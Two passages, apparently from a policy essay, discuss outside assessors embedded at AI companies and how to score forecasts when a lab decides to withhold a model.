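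AI companies have begun to work on the fifth step. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant. Amodei reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Karpf objects that such outside monitors differ from banking regulators, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The Gujarat results suggest that legislators should also consider who selects and pays the reviewers.

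Scoring is hardest when the group decides to withhold a model, because nobody can observe the harm the model would have done. The group should therefore also predict things it will see whether or not it releases the model. For example, before withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's leaders could each have written down the chance that outside assessors would find the same two faults in the next version.
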